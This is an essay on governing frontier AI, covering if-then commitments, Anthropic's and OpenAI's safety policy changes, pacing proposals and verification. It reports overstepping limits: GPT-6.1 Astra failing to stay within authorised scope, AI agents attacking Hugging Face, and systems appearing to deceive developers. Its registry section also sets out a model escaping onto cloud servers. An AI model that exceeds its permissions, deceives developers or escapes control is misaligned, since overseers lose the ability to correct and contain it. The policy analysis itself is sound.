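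Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer, so that the response starts when tests suggest that the ability is near. This amounts to setting a lower trigger, so it also causes more false alarms. He also thinks that if-then commitments don't suit harms that build up through many small incidents, and that voluntary promises won't stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He saw the commitments as prototypes for regulation, which he thought might be possible in about two years. California, New York and the EU now require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, but the developers still choose most of the contents.

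### Laws that switch on by themselves

In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Martin Skladany, a law professor at Penn State, wants legislators rather than companies to make the promises. He objects that company pledges don't cover every company, carry no penalties, and let a private firm decide how much safety is enough.

He proposes statutes whose provisions take effect when stated conditions appear. If job losses mounted, provisions such as extra unemployment benefits, higher taxes on the rich or a universal wage would start. If employment grew, other provisions would improve sick leave and cut corporate subsidies. Some provisions would work on a sliding scale, with taxes on the wealthy rising as incomes became more unequal. He would also regulate the models themselves, for example by banning developers from training models on research into human psychological weaknesses once the models reached a certain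 benchmark.

A sliding scale gives companies less reason to cheat than a single trigger does. Suppose a rule imposes its full burden of 40 on any model that scores 50 or more on a test. A company whose model would score 50 avoids the whole burden by getting the score down to 49. If the burden instead rises by 1 for each point above 10, the same change reduces the burden by only 1.

Many of Skladany's triggers are effects on society that AI may not have caused. Recessions also destroy jobs, so a law triggered by job losses must either apply whatever the cause or have an official decide whether AI was to blame. Paying benefits whatever the cause seems fine, because people who have lost their jobs need the money anyway, but it is much harder to defend banning a technology that may not be responsible. Social effects may also appear well after the capability that causes them. Laws with these triggers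 are therefore most useful for gradual harms that people can repair, which if-then commitments handle badly.

Skladany says these laws would give companies stable rules to plan around and that legislators could always amend them. But the rules are less stable if legislators can amend them. The EU postponed its requirements for high-risk systems after companies had started preparing for them, and a parliament could suspend Skladany's taxes the week before they were due.

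Passing a contingent law early still changes what happens if politicians later do nothing. The safeguard starts, when otherwise there would be none, and its opponents have to win a public vote to stop it.

### A registry of prepared responses

Company safety policies are mostly meant to prevent harm. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that companies, infrastructure operators and governments haven't agreed on what to do together if prevention fails. One of his examples is a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but can't improve itself further. No existing policy makes clear how serious that is or who should act.

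He proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. An independent technical panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would then file their plans, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The plans would be dated and follow a standard format, so that the registry's staff could compare them and suggest improvements. The scenarios could be shared widely, and the plans only with the participants and the authority.

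Suppose a model escapes onto a cloud provider's servers. The provider plans to shut those servers down immediately. The AI company plans to watch the model there for two days to find out where else it has copied itself. A hospital plans to move its records onto the same servers in any cyber emergency. Each plan makes sense by itself, but they can't all work. A reviewer who read the three plans together could spot the conflict before an emergency put lives at risk.

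Mengesha wants to reward good plans with benefits such as lighter regulation, public computing power or access to government contracts. Participants could also put up bonds, which they would lose if they reached their own trigger and failed to act. Regulators would audit participants more or less closely depending on their scores.

He anticipates several problems. The panel might choose too narrow a set of scenarios, or so many that nobody could prepare for them. Companies might file impressive plans that they can't or won't carry out, and everyone might mistake a pile of plans for readiness. Industry or officials might gain control of the panel. The bonds would also give companies a reason to file very high or vague triggers, because a company would lose money by ignoring its trigger. Reviewers would have to judge the triggers as well as the responses.

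According to Mengesha, a useful first version needs only some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises. That seems right for emergencies, in which the hospital and the cloud provider both want to contain the damage, but more doubtful for restraint. He cites Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment with uncertain thresholds as evidence that people need to know how others will respond. But the players in that experiment had made pledges to each other, and most broke them when the threshold was very uncertain. A registry without penalties would also collect pledges that nobody enforces.

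### Why a sensible promise becomes hard to keep

A company can make a promise sincerely and later find that it no longer wants to keep it. Suppose it promises to stop training at a certain trigger. The promise brings goodwill worth 10 straight away. There is a 20 percent chance that the company will ever reach the trigger, and stopping would then cost 40 if its rivals carried on. The promise is worth

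10 − 0.2 × 40 = 2,

so the company gains by making it even if it fully intends to keep it.

Once the company reaches the trigger, the calculation changes because it has already benefited from the goodwill. It would lose 40 by stopping and, say, 15 in trust by breaking its promise. The company will therefore carry on, even though it foresaw everything that has happened. Economists call this time inconsistency.

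A bond of more than 25 would change the decision, because the company would then lose more than 40 by breaking its promise. But outsiders have to be able to tell that the company has reached the trigger. If they have only a 50 percent chance of proving it, the bond has to be above 65.

It also helps if rivals stop. Suppose the company then loses only 10 by stopping, instead of 40. The prospect of losing trust is then enough by itself to make the company keep its promise. A promise to stop if everyone else stops is therefore easier to believe than a promise to stop regardless, but it doesn't help if every company is waiting for another to go first.

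The calculation leaves out the expected harm from carrying on. If the directors put that harm at 30, they should stop, because 15 + 30 is more than 40. But if rivals are carrying on, the directors may conclude that stopping would prevent very little of the harm, because most of it would happen anyway.

States have the same difficulty. *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* supports a treaty under which the leading powers would act once AI systems reached agreed red lines. A critic there asks whether this means racing to the brink and hoping to be able to stop. By then, each government would have spent years building up an industry that would lose money by stopping.

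### Anthropic's policy before and after February 2026

Of the plans now in use for advanced AI, the safety policies of AI companies come closest to adaptive plans. Tests are the signposts, capability thresholds are the triggers, and stronger safeguards are the prepared response. Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

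Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, required the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was well below it. A model that crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons needed a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. If these weren't ready and no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the required security was in place.

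Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards that it already had but changed most of its promises about the future:

| Situation | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards aren't ready for a much more capable model | Pause training until the required security is in place | Delay if Anthropic has a clear lead, or until it matches its rivals if all of them have strong safeguards |
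| Rivals go ahead without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own, but will acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act | No promise to delay |
| AI that does AI research | One threshold for a model that can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and another for dramatic acceleration | A single threshold for a model that could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
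| Theft of the most advanced models by hostile states | Anthropic must protect against it | Anthropic recommends protection to the whole industry |
| Public reporting | Summaries of test results and safeguards when it releases a model | A risk report every three to six months, and a list of safety goals with progress on each |

Anthropic's main reason, as in the worked example, is that if one developer pauses while others carry on, those with the weakest safeguards set the pace, and the careful developer can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic wrote that this situation hadn't arisen yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

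The company also gave practical reasons. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the test results were too ambiguous to persuade anyone, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness. Some of the safeguards it would need later may be impossible for a single company to achieve alone. RAND has judged that nobody can currently achieve the highest of its five security levels, which is meant to stop attacks by the most capable states. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

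One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

People disagree about what Anthropic had promised. Karnofsky defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He says that the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't match them, but he accepts that people could easily get a different impression. In the LessWrong discussion, a reader replies that the old policy came across as unconditional, and that Anthropic could simply have said that it depended on other companies.

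Both have a point, since the pledge not to train dangerous models without safeguards is in the first sentence of version 2.2, while the exception for reckless rivals is in a footnote on page 13. The original wording was also not entirely clear. Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

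Williams and Freund trace how the exception grew. In 2023 it applied only in an extreme emergency, for example if a rival was so reckless that a global catastrophe was imminent. From the second version onwards, it applied if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In version 3.0, the exception became the default. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards, which it could lower if rivals didn't match them, but it now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

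In the worked example, Anthropic now promises to stop when stopping costs 10 but not when it costs 40. This narrower promise is easier to believe but may rarely apply. A single careless rival releases the company from the condition about competitors' safeguards. If each of five rivals independently has an 80 percent chance of being careful, the chance that all five are careful is 33 percent. The other condition applies only while Anthropic is ahead. If it has a three-month lead and the safeguards take nine months, it will stop for three months and then continue without them.

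Williams and Freund were at first mostly against the change. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own policies without adding any transparency. They also think a real pause would have alarmed governments in a way a risk report can't. After a closer look they viewed the new version more favourably, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They would rather it said so beforehand if it was going to break the promise anyway.

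That is a reasonable view of Anthropic's honesty, but it weakens the case for if-then commitments. Yudkowsky is harsher in a remark quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he says he never believed in the policy and asks people to remember that he was right to call it empty. A reader there fairly asks where he had said so in advance.

### OpenAI and the Critical level

Critical is OpenAI's highest level of dangerous capability. In early August 2026, Reuters reported that the company couldn't rule out that its unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached this level in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra wherever that work didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named Astra as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, and two days later it began releasing it. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and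 Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

OpenAI did much of what an adaptive plan calls for. It acted before it was sure, made an announcement that drew attention to the danger of its own product, and restricted the dangerous part. But it gave up much less by doing this than it would have by not releasing Astra at all.

Karnofsky quotes the first version of OpenAI's rules, from 2023, which might have required a stronger response. Under that version, the company would develop a model further only if it scored "high" or below after safeguards, so it would have had to stop developing a model that was still Critical. OpenAI might have argued that Astra's refusals were a safeguard that lowered its score. In any case, the company had replaced those rules with a second version in April 2025.

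At the end of September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the scope of what it was authorised to do. Shelving a flagship model is probably the most expensive act of restraint in this record, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have been following a published trigger. The decision shows that a company will sometimes hold back a product it thinks is unsafe, but it is weaker evidence that a company would do so because of a promise it made years before.

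### Obeyed, reinterpreted or rewritten

The best-documented cases so far come from these two companies:

| Case | What the company did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biological and chemical weapons, May 2025 | Switched on the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without proof that its model had crossed the threshold | Obeyed |
| Anthropic, theft by insiders, May 2025 | Narrowed the range of thieves that ASL-3 security has to stop | Rewritten |
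| Anthropic, AI research, 10 February 2026 | Judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold, partly on subjective evidence | Arguably reinterpreted |
| Anthropic, AI research and the pause, 24 February 2026 | Replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the promise to pause | Rewritten |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Declared the model Critical and restricted its cyber capabilities | Obeyed, under rules that had changed since 2023 |
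| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Shelved the public release | No known trigger |

In May 2025, Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards and also excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the threats its security standard had to cover. These are employees who have lasting access to the systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. Anthropic called this a minor revision. People can cite that month's changes as evidence either that companies keep their promises or that they don't.

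The threshold for AI research is the most revealing case. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) decided that Opus 4.6 couldn't do all the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that this ability was becoming hard to rule out with confidence and that the decision required more subjective judgement than it would have liked. Under version 2.2 of its policy, doubt was supposed to count against the model. To its credit, Anthropic still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, which covers much of what the policy would have required, but it abolished the threshold two weeks later.

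The replacement soon became hard to judge as well. Anthropic explained in April that the new threshold means a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, compared with 2018 to 2024. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but that doesn't establish whether the threshold has been crossed. METR's comparison period began in 2024, when progress was already faster than in earlier years, which suggests that Anthropic has crossed it. The evidence against this is that METR doesn't attribute all of the speed-up to AI and that its estimate may be too high. As far as the public record shows, Anthropic hadn't declared the threshold crossed by early October.

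If it did, not much would follow automatically. Anthropic would have to get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report. It would have to delay only if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a similar model, or if all such competitors were already safer. It would struggle to show either while several companies are close in capability.

We can't estimate from these cases how often companies keep their promises, because there are only a few and they come from two companies, one of which modelled its policy on the other's. The companies obeyed two of the five known triggers in the table. Even if the five were a random sample, that result would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 5 to 85 percent.

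The known cases aren't a random sample either. If a company privately decides that a model is just below a threshold, outsiders may never learn about the decision. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's old policy gave it a reason not to declare that it had reached a threshold, since it would then have had to pay for expensive safeguards or pause. The promises that companies have kept were also fairly cheap. Anthropic says that it could introduce ASL-3 at reasonable cost. A company can have a perfect record of keeping its commitments if it rewrites each expensive one before it applies.

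### Telling revision from retreat

A defender of these companies can reply that adaptive plans are meant to be revised. Anthropic calls its policy a "living document", and it would be strange to praise London's planners for changing their deadlines but condemn Anthropic for changing its thresholds. Some of Anthropic's changes have also made the policy stricter. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could help a state's weapons programme, and in April 2026 it let the trust that helps oversee the company request outside reviews.

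An adaptive plan sets out in advance which evidence will change which action. If a company can also move the trigger whenever it is close to being met, the plan no longer constrains the company. The reply is still right that a plan should be open to revision, especially when the science of testing is so young.

The reason for a change is the best guide to whether it is a retreat. California relaxed its COVID-19 limits once vaccination had made each infection less dangerous, so a looser limit gave the same protection. London brought forward the date for its flood walls because the sea was rising faster. In both cases, the planners had learned something about the hazard. A change looks like retreat when the hazard is the same and keeping the promise has only become more burdensome.

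Anthropic has a rule of this kind for its new safety goals. It says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve" it. By that standard, the end of the pause looks mostly like a retreat. Anthropic didn't claim that its future models would be less dangerous than it had thought. It had learned that its tests were ambiguous, which is a good reason to look for better tests or leave a larger buffer. Its other reasons were about rivals, politics and safeguards it couldn't achieve alone. They may justify the decision, since a pause that let a careless rival take the lead could make the world less safe. But they only explain why the company would struggle to keep the protection in place, and people still need it.

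The timing of a policy change also matters. Anthropic changed its policy before any rival had forced it to, which is better than breaking a promise in a crisis. It also raised a threshold two weeks after admitting it could barely rule out having crossed that threshold. The company had seen problems with the policy for some time, so the timing may be a coincidence, but outsiders can't tell.

A waiting period would make such coincidences less suspicious. Anthropic can put a new version into effect the day it publishes it, once its board has approved the change. It could let stricter rules apply at once and looser ones only after six months. If capability doubled every four months, the company would have to ask for a looser trigger when its models had only about a third of the capability that sets off the old one, and it would then be less sure whom the change would benefit. Looser rules could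 also require approval from someone with no financial interest in the decision. These requirements would delay urgent corrections, so there would have to be an exception for rules that turn out to be dangerous in themselves.

Companies could also report what their old rules would have required. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* goes further and proposes that developers honour promises they might have made in 2020. Many people at that time would have wanted a halt if AI systems appeared to deceive their developers, and some systems have since appeared to do so. But nobody actually made those promises, and it is easy to choose a trigger after seeing what happened.

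Written policies don't have this weakness. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, was the ninth version in less than three years, and Anthropic keeps all the old ones on its website. Anyone can take version 2.2 and ask whether the company's best model can now do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Given the productivity gains that Anthropic's staff reported to METR, a confident "no" would be hard to defend. Under the old rules, Anthropic would then have had to explain how it had reduced the risk from a model with the wrong goals to an acceptable level.

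## Building capacity, slowing development or limiting the damage

Anthropic could rewrite its triggers partly because nobody outside the company had the power to enforce them. A government could give itself that power, but it would also need staff who can judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, and enough time to act on their findings. Building this capacity in advance would let it respond faster, and slowing AI development would give it more time. It could also prepare society to survive failures, which would make a late or mistaken response easier to correct.

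### Preparing to regulate

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) want governments to prepare to regulate AI while mostly holding back from restricting it. Their April 2026 essay, *Radical Optionality*, starts from four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that somebody will develop transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
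2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what harm or good will come of them, or how best to govern them.
3. A technology this powerful, with military uses, will eventually need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait until the systems exist.

Option value normally comes from waiting. Winter and Bullock's point is that a government that waits without preparing may find that it no longer has the option. They recommend that governments:

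- require AI companies to report test results and security measures to a government office, and to publish whatever isn't sensitive
- have independent auditors check the companies' safety policies
- protect employees who report serious dangers, even if no law has been broken
- test the leading models themselves and pay for outside testing
- help companies protect model weights and research secrets from foreign spies
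- hire more AI experts than they need today, and keep a reserve of private-sector experts for emergencies
- let agencies, rather than legislators, define which models a rule covers.

They also think the US Congress shouldn't block state AI laws until it has decided what to replace them with.

California's SB 1047 shows why the definitions matter. The bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, one of the best models of its time. The final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. If the bill had become law, legislators would have needed to pass another act to change the threshold, whereas an agency could have changed it much more quickly.

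Winter and Bullock argue against doing nothing by comparing AI with nuclear technology. Many people think governments regulated nuclear power too heavily, but hardly anyone wants private citizens to be able to buy nuclear weapons. If AI turns out to have military uses on that scale, governments will step in sooner or later, and an unprepared government may harm the industry without protecting the public.

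Winter and Bullock oppose strict early rules because governments are bad at predicting technology and find it hard to change course afterwards. For example, Congress passed a law on home taping of music in 1992, but personal computers soon made the law mostly irrelevant. Restrictions in democracies also wouldn't stop research in authoritarian states. Some people argue that even a tiny chance of extinction outweighs any benefit, but Winter and Bullock reply that AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic.

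They admit that this leaves them with no reliable way to compare the risks with the benefits. They rely instead on the observation that new technologies have usually done more good than harm. That record is encouraging, but it could never include a technology that killed everyone. Readers who aren't convinced can still support the measures, which are much more likely to become law than a ban.

### How much preparation costs

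Winter and Bullock expect their measures to cost taxpayers money but have a negligible effect on innovation. This claim is most believable for reporting requirements. They estimate that a rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each send the government one email every few months. The companies asked for changes but didn't object to the basic idea. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order on AI.

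Flexible definitions make the law less predictable for companies. Winter and Bullock think legislators probably put the $100 million threshold in SB 1047 to reassure start-ups that the law wouldn't affect them. If an agency can lower the threshold, start-ups lose that reassurance, and investors may worry about rules that don't exist yet.

Giving outsiders access to a company is also difficult. In September 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Zvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither has fully kept the promise, because protecting trade secrets makes such access expensive and annoying. He still thinks the evaluators are doing good. But if companies that volunteered found this difficult, a company that resents its auditors will find plenty of reasons to show them less.

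To protect a model's weights from a foreign intelligence service, a company might have to limit which researchers can use the model and from where. These limits slow experiments. Winter and Bullock keep the burden low by proposing voluntary standards, perhaps as a condition of federal contracts. But a company in a hurry could decline the contracts and keep its weaker security.

The measures are less burdensome than a ban, but several would reduce innovation somewhat. That need not count against them. Winter and Bullock would spend almost unlimited public money on a measure with a 5 percent chance of helping, because so much is at stake. The same reasoning would support a security rule that delayed every model by a week and made theft much less likely.

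### Whether there is time to use the capacity

Suppose a government needs three years to build the capacity it wants, and transformative AI is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten years. If the government starts now, it has a 70 percent chance of being ready in time. If it waits two years for clearer signs, the chance falls to 50 percent. If the arrival is instead equally likely at any moment in the next four years, the government has a 25 percent chance if it starts now and no chance if it waits two years.

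People who expect transformative AI soon therefore have the strongest reason to start immediately, even though they have the least reason to expect to finish. They should begin with the work that helps earliest. A reporting rule could produce useful information within months of taking effect, and a government that needs a hundred experts benefits from the first ten. A new testing institute with its own secure computers may come too late.

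An agency can also have excellent staff and no power to act. Suppose its testers find that an unreleased model could help terrorists. If no law lets the agency delay the release, it has to ask the company to wait or go to Congress. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-moving walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. By Winter and Bullock's count, Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. They use this figure to argue against blocking state laws, but it is also a problem for their own plan, which assumes that legislators will act once the need is clear.

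Emergency powers would close this gap, but Winter and Bullock leave them out because governments can abuse them. They cite a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, in which the government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. A government might need the same powers, such as the power to force a company to modify a model, in a real emergency.

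They prefer measures that protect citizens without making them much easier to threaten, and suggest allowing officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. This reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because a government that knows exactly what every unreleased model can do also knows which one to demand for its own use.

The conditional laws described in the last section are a possible compromise, and Winter and Bullock include them among their flexible rules. For instance, a law could let an agency hold back a model for 60 days if two independent testers found a listed danger, and require a court's approval for any longer delay. That would be fast enough for many threats and give officials much less room for abuse than a general emergency power would.

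Companies may meanwhile try to limit what governments can do. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports Bullock's complaint that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October 2026. The draft would have overridden certain state AI laws and stopped the government from blocking a dangerous model unless catastrophic harm was imminent. Officials gain very little from preparing early if they can act only when harm is imminent.

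### Slowing the frontier

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI research might soon be automated and that AI capabilities could then advance faster than people can understand or control them. Because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for managing the pace of AI development across companies and countries.

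At this stage, pacing is another form of capacity building, because the signatories didn't call for a slowdown now and disagree about whether one would be wise. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He signed because he prefers a planned approach to a panicked one.

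By September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for the slowdown itself, for two reasons. First, Amodei says AI has been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it helps build its successors. Second, he fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

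He proposes three steps. AI companies would let evaluators work inside them permanently, as banks sometimes do with their supervisors. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way. Finally, democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states, chiefly China.

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed this with an outline for legislation. As Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes it, the legislation would let regulators block the training or release of a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety, although Amodei doesn't say what the thresholds should be. It would also make a company that had trained a much more capable model wait 60 to 90 days before using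 it to help develop the next one, except for safety work. Anthropic has started with a wait of 14 days.

How much a wait slows progress depends on how long a new model takes to build. The table shows how many months capability would take to rise from 1/64 of the critical level to the critical level, assuming each model is twice as capable as the last and nothing useful happens during the wait.

| Time to build each model | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
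|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 24 | 27 | 42 |
| 1 month | 6 | 9 | 24 |

The top row overstates the effect, because people and older models would keep working during the wait. The bottom row is more important. If AI systems become good enough to build a successor in a month, a 90-day wait would make capability double about every four months instead of every month. The rule therefore works best against the runaway acceleration that makes adaptive planning hopeless. It also guarantees people a minimum time to study each model before the next one exists.

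Critics think this is far too little. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI told TechCrunch that the waiting periods were "too fast" and that nothing in the proposals would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. In the bottom row, capability still reaches the critical level in two years, which partly supports his view. Companies could also wait less often by making each model a bigger improvement, or avoid waiting by releasing small upgrades, none of which counts as "much more capable".

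### Halts and the jump afterwards

Others want to stop development altogether. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. MIRI had published a draft international agreement in 2025, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips, and forbid research that leads towards superintelligence.

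Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first or the world to lose the technology's benefits, and he believes that companies can build it safely. Zvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. Such a pause would answer the objection about authoritarian states and leave only the other two.

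A halt can also make change more sudden. Suppose companies stop training large models for a year but keep improving their methods and stockpiling chips. If better methods and more chips would normally have doubled capability every four months, the first model after the halt could be up to eight times as capable as the last one before it. Regulators would miss the intermediate models they might have learned from.

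Elon Musk's view of pacing has a similar drawback. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports him saying that research probably won't slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse in the short term. But capabilities would keep growing inside the companies, and outsiders would have to judge the danger from older models.

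### What verification has to detect

A pledge to halt is worth little if a country can break it secretly. In the repeated game between two rivals, restraint became harder to sustain the longer cheating could go unnoticed. Inspectors would have to look for several kinds of cheating.

A data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide, but a few thousand chips in an ordinary warehouse are much easier to conceal. Inspectors would therefore need to trace chips from the factory and account for missing ones.

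Inspectors can't detect forbidden uses of declared chips just by counting them, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Inspectors also need some record of what the chips computed that the owner can't falsify. The owner will want to keep trade and military secrets out of that record.

A country that steals or copies a rival's model weights can skip most of the training, and inspectors who count training runs would not detect this.

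*Research on better methods* is the hardest to detect, because much of it needs few chips, and it gradually makes the other checks less useful. Suppose a forbidden model requires 100,000 chips for three months, and a country has hidden 5,000. Training the model on the hidden chips would take five years. If better methods cut the required computing by two thirds each year, it would take 20 months after one year of research, and just over two months after three years. Progress would probably be slower under a halt, since researchers also need chips for experiments. But a chip limit that is safe today won't stay safe unless research slows too or inspectors keep tightening the limit. MIRI concedes that new methods could undermine its agreement.

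Embedding evaluators in a company is a small-scale trial of verification. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, six METR researchers have had access to Anthropic's new models since mid-October, with privileges similar to employees'. They may well discover whether Anthropic keeps a 14-day wait, but not what a company that refuses to admit them is doing.

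Spying could fill some of the gaps. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Parties to a treaty could use weaker evidence, because they would need only enough to request an inspection. If the rival refused, they would have to decide whether to end the halt without knowing whether the rival had broken it.

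### What a slowdown costs

A country that slows AI development alone can delay the danger by no more than its lead over rivals. Suppose American companies would reach the critical level in 24 months and Chinese companies nine months later, in month 33. If the United States slows down so that capability doubles every six months instead of every four, its companies get there in month 36. Chinese companies still get there in month 33, so the world gains only nine months.

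Amodei hopes that slowing down might provide "an extra year or two", but says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). To gain two years, the United States would need China to slow down too, either by agreement or because it lacked the means to continue. Amodei also supports tighter controls on chip exports and measures against distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. These measures protect the American lead, but they also give China a reason to see his whole proposal as hostile.

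Zvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests and doubts that China would advance the frontier much on its own. If Chinese companies mostly follow American ones, a slowdown in America would slow them too, and the example above would be too pessimistic.

Companies face the same problem over shorter periods. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. That is only about a third of the doubling time, but Amodei calls it very substantial because the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.

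*Lost benefits.* Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Suppose that slowing AI for a year delays medical advances that would have saved 10 million people, and that a catastrophe would kill a billion. The slowdown saves lives on average if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. People who also care about future generations might accept a slowdown that reduces the risk by less. Pacing would probably sacrifice fewer benefits than a complete stop, since scientists could still use the existing models and some of the new ones.

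Whether a year reduces the risk by that much depends on what people do with it. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anybody or act on their own, so researchers couldn't have learned much about the dangers from them. He calls today's models a gold mine of insight. If MIRI's argument about weaker systems is correct, even today's models may not reveal what researchers most need to know.

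*Concentrated power.* If AI development is slowed, somebody has to decide who may proceed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to leaving this decision to the AI industry and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, is worried about the regulator instead. He complains that Amodei explains how to control AI but not how to control the officials who could switch it off, and he warns that incumbents could write rules that shut out newcomers.

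Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulators can't yet tell which future models will be dangerous. Companies could therefore get official approval while continuing as before, which might be worse than no rule if it made the public less watchful. A rule that applied the same waiting period to every company would give officials less discretion to abuse, but someone would still have to decide which models it covered.

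### Where governments stand

President Trump rejected the slowdown in September. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Trump and China's government could therefore each portray a slowdown as helping the other country.

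Later that month, the two governments made a smaller agreement, which set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents to each other. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence", and the Chinese State Council calls it AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, and neither mentions a limit on the speed of development.

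On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. He also said the two sides should have no illusions about their differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The two presidents were due to meet at a summit in Shenzhen the following week.

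Shared tests and an incident channel are useful for a future halt, because the two countries would have to agree on what to measure and whom to call. The countries are still far from letting each other's inspectors into their data centres. According to Punto Informatico, the Democratic majority in the new US Congress could improve the chances of an AI law, but Trump can veto it.

The AI companies sound keener on a slowdown than the governments do. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the July letter, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said slowing down might give society time to "harden around these new capability levels". His argument assumes that society would use the time to strengthen its defences.

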